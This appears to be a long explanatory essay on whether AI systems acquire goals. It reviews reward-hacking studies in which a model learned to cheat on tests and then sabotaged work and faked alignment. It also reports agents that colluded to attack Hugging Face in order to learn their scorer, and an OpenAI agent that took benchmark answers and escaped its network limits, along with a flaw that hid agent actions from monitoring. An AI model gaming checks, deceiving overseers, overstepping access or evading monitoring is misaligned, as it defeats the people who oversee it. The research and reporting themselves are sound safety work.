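Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting a fault in the scoring, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. Learning to do this resembles evolution more closely than training on examples of bad code does, because nobody demonstrates the behaviour and it becomes common only because it scores well.

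In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this question using coding tasks from the company's own training and a model they had also trained on documents about reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises their finding that after the model learned to cheat on the tasks, it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims.

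Preventing the cheating stopped this wider misbehaviour, and so did varied safety training. More surprisingly, the researchers also largely prevented it by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, even though the model could still cheat. This method is known as inoculation prompting.

The model was rewarded for the same behaviour whether or not it had permission to cheat, so reward alone cannot explain the difference. People make a similar distinction. Someone who hits a stranger might learn from it that they are a violent person, but a boxer who hits an opponent in the ring has done nothing wrong and learns no such thing. The model seems to have learned from each act of cheating what sort of character it was, and what it learned depended on whether the cheating was permitted.

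Other teams have had mixed results. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced both the harm and the remedy, with four or five training runs per condition. It also tested whether specially written documents could teach a model in advance that cheating was acceptable. The model behaved as if it believed this, but learning to cheat still made it misaligned. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the Anthropic study with openly available models. The models reliably learned to cheat but became misaligned much less consistently. A reader of the paper noticed that a prompt asking the model to cheat had led to the highest average misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result, though most rates were low and the margins of error were wide.

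Permission may also work partly by tying the cheating to the words that permit it. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time when the prompt pointed out a loophole and almost never when the researchers removed that sentence. The meaning of the words matters too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that unrelated instructions worked much less well than instructions to cheat. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites research that attributes part of the benefit to having any fixed prompt in training. It also cites research in which the method gave only partial protection during reinforcement learning. Dubiński's team found that even a harmless prompt of a similar form could bring the bad behaviour back. These limits matter in practice because Anthropic's risk reports describe using the method for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

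Cheating became common because it was rewarded, in the same way that evolution produces a drive. The sabotage and pretence that came with it earned no reward in training, so they look more like other traits of a dishonest character.

### Consistent preferences and weak incentives

Another way to look for goals is to ask a model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that would explain all of a model's choices:

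P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they chose the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

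Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues also borrowed a measure from the theory of inclusive fitness. They described outcomes in which an AI is copied, multiplied the benefit to the copies by their similarity to the original, and compared the results with each model's utilities. The correlation was above 50% for some models, although the researchers call this work preliminary.

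Developers didn't choose these values, but that doesn't mean the models have a drive to reproduce. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika's team attributes to overlap in the models' training text. Human writing often treats survival and having descendants as good.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that the preferences are less consistent than they seem. They rewrote 100 of the outcomes in seven versions, each with more of whatever made the outcome attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison only if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved.

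| Model | Comparisons passed without reasoning | Comparisons passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This is a strict test because seven versions involve six steps, and a single reversal fails the whole comparison. If a model got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 74% of comparisons (0.95⁶). The best result in the table is therefore compatible with mistakes on about one step in twenty, and the worst with about one in five. That makes the conflict with *Utility Engineering* smaller than it appears. But the middle-sized model did best, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale.

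*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the preferences Mazeika's team found persisted through translation into seven languages and rewording, but argues that the setting in which people use a model can change them.

A more serious objection is that a preference may not motivate anything. An animal that prefers one food to another will usually work harder to get it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven models would also work harder for what they preferred. They first confirmed that each model had consistent preferences, which predicted 94.4% of its choices on new pairs. They then asked each model to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without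 knowing which outcome was at stake.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no measurable difference to the quality of the models' work, though they did better when told to try hard or to play an expert, and worse when success would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a model will act on the underlying preferences elsewhere. The models seem to have acquired opinions more clearly than desires, although Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which preferences did predict a model's refusals and its advice about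 donations.

### Systematic and random errors

A system pursuing the wrong goal should keep making mistakes in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true by giving models the same tasks many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. If the right answer is 0, a model that always answers 3 has a bias² of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9, but only the first model errs in the same direction every time.

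The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Task difficulty explains part of this, but the pattern also held within a single question. When a model happened to reason longer than usual, its errors were less consistent, though its accuracy was about the same.

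Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

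Hägele and his colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This favours people who doubt that training produces reliable inner optimisers. But all the tasks with measurable bias had a known right answer, and the researchers believe the training had generally rewarded the right thing. They warn that bias could come to dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing, which is what happens in reward hacking. Random errors also offer less protection when people run many copies and keep the best or most common result. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to their number but left bias unchanged.

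### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. The attack began during a test of hacking skill that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and from Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any success obtained improperly. So they looked for ways to make improper work appear legitimate,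 which led to the attack.

One reading is that the agents took an assigned task too far. Some of them ran on an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. They were told to succeed, and many had no honest way to do so. Learning how the scorer worked was a sensible step towards passing, so their interest in it doesn't show that they cared about scoring for its own sake. A person under pressure to meet an impossible target may also falsify results without any lasting desire to deceive.

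The other reading is that the models had acquired a drive to satisfy scorers. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They also expected the scorer to reject it, which suggests they knew the test had a different purpose. If reinforcement learning had rewarded them for passing thousands of automatic checks, a general tendency to find out what a checker accepts would have increased their reward on many of them. This tendency would then resemble the taste for sweetness, which led early humans to many different foods. The mechanism is the same as in reward hacking, and this is the best case in these studies for something like an evolved drive in a language model.

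Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. This is hard to explain as commitment to their own assignments, or as a drive to raise their own scores unless training had somehow rewarded helping other agents. Imitation may be a better explanation, because human writing is full of people who make sacrifices for a team. The agents also differed in their behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious.

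The agents read each other's messages, so the 700 attackers are not independent examples of the same motive, and their number makes the evidence look stronger than it is. METR also had to rely heavily on AI systems it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse more than a thousand very long records. An agent's written reasoning may not show everything that influenced its actions.

### An experiment to separate the two readings

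The CoinRun researchers moved the coin away from the end of the level and discovered what their agent had learned. A similar experiment could distinguish doing the assigned task from passing the test. In a sealed environment, researchers would give agents harmless programming problems, half of them impossible, and an automatic scorer that the agents could study. Each agent would work alone, with a limited number of actions, under one of three sets of instructions.

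| Instructions | Prediction if agents take their task too far | Prediction if agents have a drive to satisfy scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Get a pass from the scorer | They study the scorer when stuck | They study the scorer when stuck |
| Solve the problem or report honestly that it is impossible, even though the scorer will fail that report | They report that it is impossible | They keep looking for a way to pass |
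| Solve the problem and ignore the scorer, which is switched off | They leave it alone | They leave it alone if they want passes, but still study it if they want to know how scoring works |

The second set of instructions matters most because it puts the user's request in conflict with the score. The third distinguishes wanting a pass from being curious about scorers, much as a wall that the CoinRun agent could move through distinguished "move right" from "reach the wall".

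Each agent should first explain what the user would count as success, so that researchers can exclude agents that misunderstood. The researchers should also vary the wording widely, since Dubiński's models misbehaved only when the context contained some reminder of their training. They would also need to include an instruction already known to change the agents' behaviour, like Zhou and Ackerman's request for more effort. Without it, finding no difference might only mean that the experiment was too insensitive.

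Running the same test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training would help to show where the behaviour came from. A drive produced by reward should be weak before reinforcement learning and grow as the model practises on automatically scored tasks. An imitated character should be easier to find in the earlier copies, and should change when the instructions describe the agent as, say, a careful auditor instead of a competitor. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Outsiders would need the company's saved copies and training records to do this.

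If most agents given the second set of instructions said the impossible problems could not be solved, better-written tasks might have prevented much of what happened in July. But if the agents correctly explained what the user wanted and kept trying to fool the scorer, clearer instructions would not be enough, and developers would have to change what they reward in training.

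## Whether advanced AI can be kept a tool

Developers who can't be sure what goals training has produced could avoid some of the risk by building what Karnofsky calls a tool, a system that reports the best action and leaves a person to carry it out. Any company can still do this with a language model. Whether companies will do it depends on how much they would gain by removing the person, and on whether a system that only makes plans is safe enough to justify giving up that gain.

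### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. The simpler one is that people are slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. If a person takes a share h of the original time and the software becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

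1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

Gwern's example is a trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision. Making the software ten times as fast makes the whole process 1.8 times as fast. The process can never run more than twice as fast as before, however fast the software becomes.

The benefit of removing the person also grows as the software improves. Suppose a job takes ten hours, five for the software to do the work and five for a person to check it.

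| Speed of the software | Time with the check | Time without the check | Gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 hours | 5 hours | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 5 hours 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 5 hours 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 101 times |

A careful company might accept finishing half as many jobs as its rivals, but it would find it much harder to accept finishing a hundredth as many.

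Human approval may also become a less useful check. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People who approve answers they can't judge provide little protection, and they lose the skill they would need to do better.

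Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the move to agents in some fields, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. The argument is strongest where speed matters a lot and mistakes do little harm. A hospital that takes a day to approve a treatment plan loses much less than a trading firm that takes a day to approve a trade.

### Learning by choosing

Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a component fails. Testing a component at every degree would take about 1,000 tests. A program that chooses each test based on the last result can start at 500, move to 250 or 750, and keep halving the range. It needs only ten tests, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

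A network can choose which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to calculate, which examples to train on and how to design its successor. Gwern gives a short proof that agents should never do worse than tools. An agent can always act like a tool by only answering questions, so it can match the tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough training to recognize when action helps.

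Gwern uses "agent" much more broadly than Karnofsky did. One of Gwern's examples is attention, the arithmetic that gives some words more weight than others, and by that standard a translation program is an agent. The program that tests components chooses its own experiments, but it isn't scored on what the engineer does with the answer. Gwern therefore gives a good reason to let a system choose its data and calculations, but a weaker one to let it spend money or send messages. These two kinds of freedom are harder to separate when the most useful data are on the internet, because a model that learns by searching needs some access to outside systems.

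### Problems with a machine that only plans

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that an instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else is easy to write in English but hard to program. He divided the imagined planner into four parts that nobody knew how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to predict the results of actions, one to find good plans without checking every possible one, and one to explain the chosen plan.

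Yudkowsky worried about a planner's explanations because the full reason for a plan may be too long for anyone to follow. Deep Blue, for example, moved a pawn on the basis of a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. Programmers would therefore have to define what counts as a good explanation, and he thought simple definitions would go wrong.

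One of his readers imagined a patient who asks a program for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program reports that he will certainly die soon, and he despairs and ends his life. His death makes the prediction accurate and also meets his request, because it ends the disease at no cost. The earlier example of the two bridges showed that a program can mislead people if it scores its reports by what happens afterwards. The patient's case shows that scoring reports for accuracy is also unsafe if a report can cause what it predicts.

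Language models have since made two of Yudkowsky's four parts look less difficult, because they usually understand a request and can explain an answer in plain words. It is still hard to know whether the explanation is complete. That uncertainty matters less when an answer is easier to check than to find. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells before any patient receives it, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof, but no comparable test exists for a plan to reform a country's tax system.

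Stuart Armstrong raised a different problem in *Tools want to become agents*. When someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which may be faster and cleverer than anybody on the staff. For many goals, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues them. The tool needs no desire for freedom to recommend this, since it only has to rank the plans correctly. If a shop asks how to answer 1,000 emails a day, the tool might well suggest connecting itself to the shop's inbox, and a human consultant might suggest the same.

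A reader objected that a tool told to do one limited thing and then stop would not create an agent that carries on. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. The user could refuse a plan that openly said "make me an agent", but Armstrong thought the plan might instead be a complicated scheme that would do this as a side effect.

Another reader asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seemed a good idea. This concern was closer to what happened. Without needing a model to suggest it, developers gave language models web search, then the ability to run code, then control of whole computers, because customers found each addition useful.

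### Services instead of a single agent

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that forecasters expected advanced AI to be an agent because they modeled intelligence on the human mind. He says studies of AI's future have often made "tacitly biological assumptions". Engineers, unlike evolution, can build abilities separately and decide how to combine them.

Drexler proposes an alternative he calls comprehensive AI services, in which companies develop a growing range of systems that each perform a limited task. Some of these services develop new services, so the range could eventually cover everything a superintelligent agent could do. His example is a translation system, which benefits from knowing a lot about the world but whose job ends when it has produced the text. Agents would still exist as one kind of product among many, but progress wouldn't depend on them.

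Drexler's answer to Gwern's point about speed is that people can guide and monitor a process without taking part in every step. In the ten-hour job, staff could inspect a sample of finished work while the software continued, which would preserve most of the speed. However, they would find some mistakes only after the software had acted on them. Drexler thinks this is acceptable in basic AI research, which he distinguishes from applications that affect the outside world. The Hugging Face attack weakens that distinction because it began in an internal test.

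He did not think services would be safe by default. They could help criminals, create addictive products or make dangerous agents easier to build. He wrote that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study, and he thought competition might favour systems whose advice was appealing rather than good.

AI companies have followed only part of this picture. They sell AI as a service and use it to develop more AI, but instead of building many specialised systems, they usually train one general model and give it different instructions and software for each job. A program that can only translate won't break into a computer, however badly it malfunctions, but a general model translating a document may also know how to do that. The general model's limits therefore depend on its instructions, its training and the access it has.

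### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most developed recent proposal for keeping AI a tool in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that the field has pursued intelligence and agency together because people have both. They want to build a system with intelligence but no agency, which they call Scientist AI.

It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It does not rely on a single favourite theory, but averages over all of them, giving more weight to those that the data support:

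P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, given the theory).

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete a folder, and Scientist AI has to estimate the chance of serious harm. On one theory, which is 90% probable, the folder holds temporary files and the chance of harm is 1%. On the other, which is 10% probable, it holds customer records and the chance of harm is 60%. The estimate is

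0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069,

or about 7%. If the company's limit is 2%, the system blocks the command. A system that considered only the likelier theory would have reported 1% and let it through.

Bengio and his colleagues call this use a guardrail. They also expect Scientist AI to help human scientists with research and to help people design safer advanced AI. The guardrail partly answers Gwern's first argument, because it checks each action at the speed of software, without a five-hour wait for a person. But the system it checks is still an agent, so here Scientist AI makes agents safer without replacing them.

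Scientist AI, the non-agentic system proposed by Bengio and colleagues, could also recommend experiments. It would estimate how much each test would reveal and leave a laboratory to run the most informative one. Bengio and colleagues think this makes it unnecessary to train agents by reinforcement learning for scientific discovery, a direct reply to the view that only agents can choose their own data well.

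Several features are meant to keep Scientist AI from becoming an agent. Its training objective does not depend on what happens in the world after it answers, so training does not reward it for influencing people. The objective has one best solution, and Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it. The system keeps no memory between questions. It can also answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on events, which would stop it from favouring election forecasts that changed the vote.

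That last feature has a drawback, because a tool that advises many people sometimes has to account for the effects of its advice to advise them well. Gwern points out that so many drivers follow navigation apps that the apps change the traffic they describe. An app that ignored its own influence would report that a side road was clear, and the drivers it sent there would then block the road.

The design also can't stop the owner from turning the system into an agent. The owner could ask it which command is most likely to achieve a goal, have other software run that command, report the result back to the system and ask again. A system that understands agents well enough to predict them also contains much of what is needed to build one. Gwern noticed that GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could convincingly play the part of an agent.

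Progress since 2025 has been mainly theoretical. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025, and it had about 30 employees by February 2026. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a paper with a mathematical safety case for a predictor that has no goals of its own. LawZero's non-technical overview lists goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system) among the things agency depends on. A proof about an ideal predictor is useful, but a real network only approximates the ideal, and the difference could matter most in the unusual cases where a guardrail is needed. No Scientist AI as generally capable as a leading language model seems to exist yet.

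### How the 2012 forecast turned out

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Yudkowsky thought this overlooked most software, because people tend to forget the programs that don't ask for their approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without suggesting the change to the driver, and a trading program buys shares in microseconds.

Participants in an online discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), compared the forecast with what had happened in the eleven years since. One credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing chatbots and other generative AI, which produce something for a person to use. But the same participant thought Gwern's view was proving more accurate, because companies were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

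Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Both companies' figures are self-reported.

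Amdahl's law applies here too. If agents did their share of the two-to-four-hour work instantly and people did the other 54% at their old speed, the work would go about 1.9 times as fast (1 / 0.54). The real limit may be higher, because agents probably save some time on tasks they can't finish alone. But the work left to people still limits the speedup, so a company that already has capable agents will want to hand that work over too.

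OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Either would be a large sacrifice for a research team, so the answers support Gwern's economic argument better than a thought experiment does, although people don't always do what they say in surveys.

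Karnofsky's forecast was partly right, since the first widely used language models were mostly tools. But he was wrong to expect tools to be the default for the most advanced systems, at least in programming and AI research. His forecast was about AGI, and people still disagree about whether any current system qualifies.

Agents have also turned out to be easier to instruct than some people feared. In 2017 Soares used the task of filling a cauldron to show how hard it is to specify a goal, since a machine that maximised the chance of a full cauldron might flood the room. A participant in the 2023 discussion replied that a robot controlled by a language model would probably just fill it. This makes building agents instead of tools less dangerous than it looked in 2012, but some danger remains because an agent can understand what someone wants and still do something else.

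### OpenAI's pause of tool use

In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped its most capable models from acting as agents, after an incident described in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. On September 20, an agent in a training run had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. When its search program returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query other search engines, but the queries failed. It then guessed that the question came from a public test called BrowseComp, downloaded the test's questions and scoring script from the offline copy, and looked there for the answer. It also found a gap in the network's restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet.

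OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. "Tool-use" means that the model uses software, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. This is almost the opposite of "tool AI", despite the similar name. A model without such software can only answer questions, so the pause turned agents back into something like Karnofsky's tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed incidents involving federal websites, but in its report OpenAI attributes the pause to the escape on September 20.

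An earlier pause was narrower. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold, while smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. The September pause also covered evaluations and the company's own use of its best models as agents.

Customers seem to have kept their access throughout the pause. When it ended, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference", which suggests that it had never stopped running models for the public. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests per business user to its large reasoning models rose 3.5 times between April 20 and November 22. That figure doesn't isolate the days of the pause, but it shows no lasting loss of demand.

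Agents also helped to end OpenAI's pause in training. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, but did not announce this until October 23. It had decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident, even though the scoring had correctly penalised the model's behaviour.

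The restored agents have less access than before. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access. This is closer to Drexler's approach of limiting what a system can reach than to a return to tools, and it depends on the barriers holding. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

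The pause shows that a company can withdraw agency from its best models within days, but it is little evidence of whether a company could keep it withdrawn. OpenAI's researchers did not choose to go on working without agents. In October, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. Some of that increase may just be a return to normal. If researchers had stopped using agents completely for 11 of September's 30 days, going back to their earlier level would have raised the monthly average by 58%.

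By November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing more lasting limits, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios. They were considering whether to keep some future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt, and OpenAI released two new models on November 17. Keeping a model inside the laboratory wouldn't make it a tool, since the agents that caused trouble in July and September were running in internal tests and training.

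Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has instead proposed that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). A company that pauses alone loses ground to any rival that carries on, and a shared limit would address this. It would also limit the reward for removing people, because in the ten-hour job the gain from dropping the check rises from 2 times to 101 times only if the software keeps improving.

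Developers would first have to agree on how to measure capability. One of Pachocki's suggestions is to use a model's error in predicting text. But each company trains on different data, and reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without changing the error measured at the end of pretraining. A limit based on that measure alone could leave companies free to keep adding agency.

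## How the choice of comparison affects the public, researchers and law

Pachocki's shared limit on AI would need support from lawmakers and voters, most of whom know AI through comparisons with familiar things such as an assistant or a brain. Writers on AI often assume these comparisons change what people fund, trust and permit. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but much of the evidence is indirect.

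### The perceptron in the newspapers

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research announced in Washington that it was paying for Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine that learned by changing its connections. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the demonstration, in which Rosenblatt simulated the machine on an IBM computer and showed it squares on the left or right of a field. The perceptron learned to tell left from right after 30 to 40 examples, and the New York Times reported 97 correct answers in 100 trials.

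The newspaper also reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* quotes a second New York Times headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". But the simulated perceptron had learned only where a square was. It compared images by how much they overlapped on its "retina". Olazaran explains that it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared at random on either side.

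Some of these claims came from Rosenblatt himself. In an article for his laboratory's magazine that summer, he promised a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control" (Rosenblatt, 1958). A year later he wrote that it could have original ideas. Yet he later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. Marshall Yovits, who managed the Navy's funding, told Olazaran that a government office has to publicise its work to keep public support.

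Olazaran disputes the popular account that these exaggerations provoked a backlash. In that account, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved that the machine had severe limits, and funding moved to symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules. Olazaran shows that Rosenblatt acknowledged many of the limits himself and that Rosenblatt's rivals attracted similar publicity. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though Minsky denied saying it. Olazaran thinks the article probably helped the robot project it described get funding, so exaggerated press claims did not always damage a field.

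In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that people read the 1969 proofs as the end of neural networks because symbolic AI had become established and controlled resources. This explains why they drew such a broad conclusion from proofs about a simple type of network. Olazaran's method sets aside the question of which side was technically right, but the limits shown in the proofs were real. Neural networks revived in the 1980s partly because researchers had a practical way to train networks with several layers. The comparison with the brain attracted attention in 1958, but its effect on later funding is hard to separate from these causes.

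### Programs called "UNDERSTAND"

Names can also mislead the people who write the programs. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised his fellow AI researchers for giving programs misleading names. He says, in a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". The researcher has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may fool himself more than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince people that it understands something.

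Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* gives another of McDermott's examples. A program might store the statement that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second label G1073, the program works exactly as before, but it no longer seems to contain any knowledge about minds.

Developers call the text that language models write before they answer "reasoning" or a "chain of thought". Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues think these names give researchers false confidence in the models, and prefer "intermediate computations", according to a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*.

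A neutral name makes it easier to see that researchers still have to find out whether the text reveals what produced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the text mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. An investigator who took the text for a full record of the model's thinking would have missed most of these hints. But a neutral name could also mislead people if it persuaded them to ignore the text. METR learned a good deal about the Hugging Face attack from what the agents wrote.

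Freire and colleagues also cite Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng, who used an automatic measure and found that descriptions of AI as human-like were becoming more common in the abstracts of computer science papers. To find out whether this vocabulary distorts researchers' judgement, someone would have to give them the same results described in different words and compare their predictions.

### The metaphors Americans choose

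Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of public metaphors for AI, *From tools to thieves*. In 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain why. They removed answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790. A program then grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors.

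Tools and brains were the most common comparisons, at about 10% each, followed by search engines at 9% and assistants and robots at 8% each. About 2% of people compared AI to a friend and 1% to a god, while only 57 people called it a thief.

To measure anthropomorphism, the researchers had a language model estimate whether a human or non-human pronoun would fit the sentence better:

score = log (probability of "he" or "she" / probability of "it").

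For example, if the model gives "he" or "she" a probability of 0.6 and "it" a probability of 0.2 for "AI is a teacher", the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Any score above zero counts as human-like. Another program scored warmth and competence by measuring how close each answer was in meaning to lists of words that psychologists associate with those qualities.

The automatic scores for warmth are crude. In the researchers' own examples, "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" score as warm, while a friend who "cant get up and leave" scores as cold. Such errors may partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but they make small differences hard to trust.

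Over the survey period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and the average warmth score by 41%, while the average competence score fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant and less often to a computer or search engine. The survey ended before agents that run their own commands became common, so its results may not reflect current opinion.

Cheng and colleagues then tried to predict how much each person trusted AI.

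| Information used to predict trust | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and date | 12% |
| The same, plus which of the 20 metaphors the person chose | 15% |
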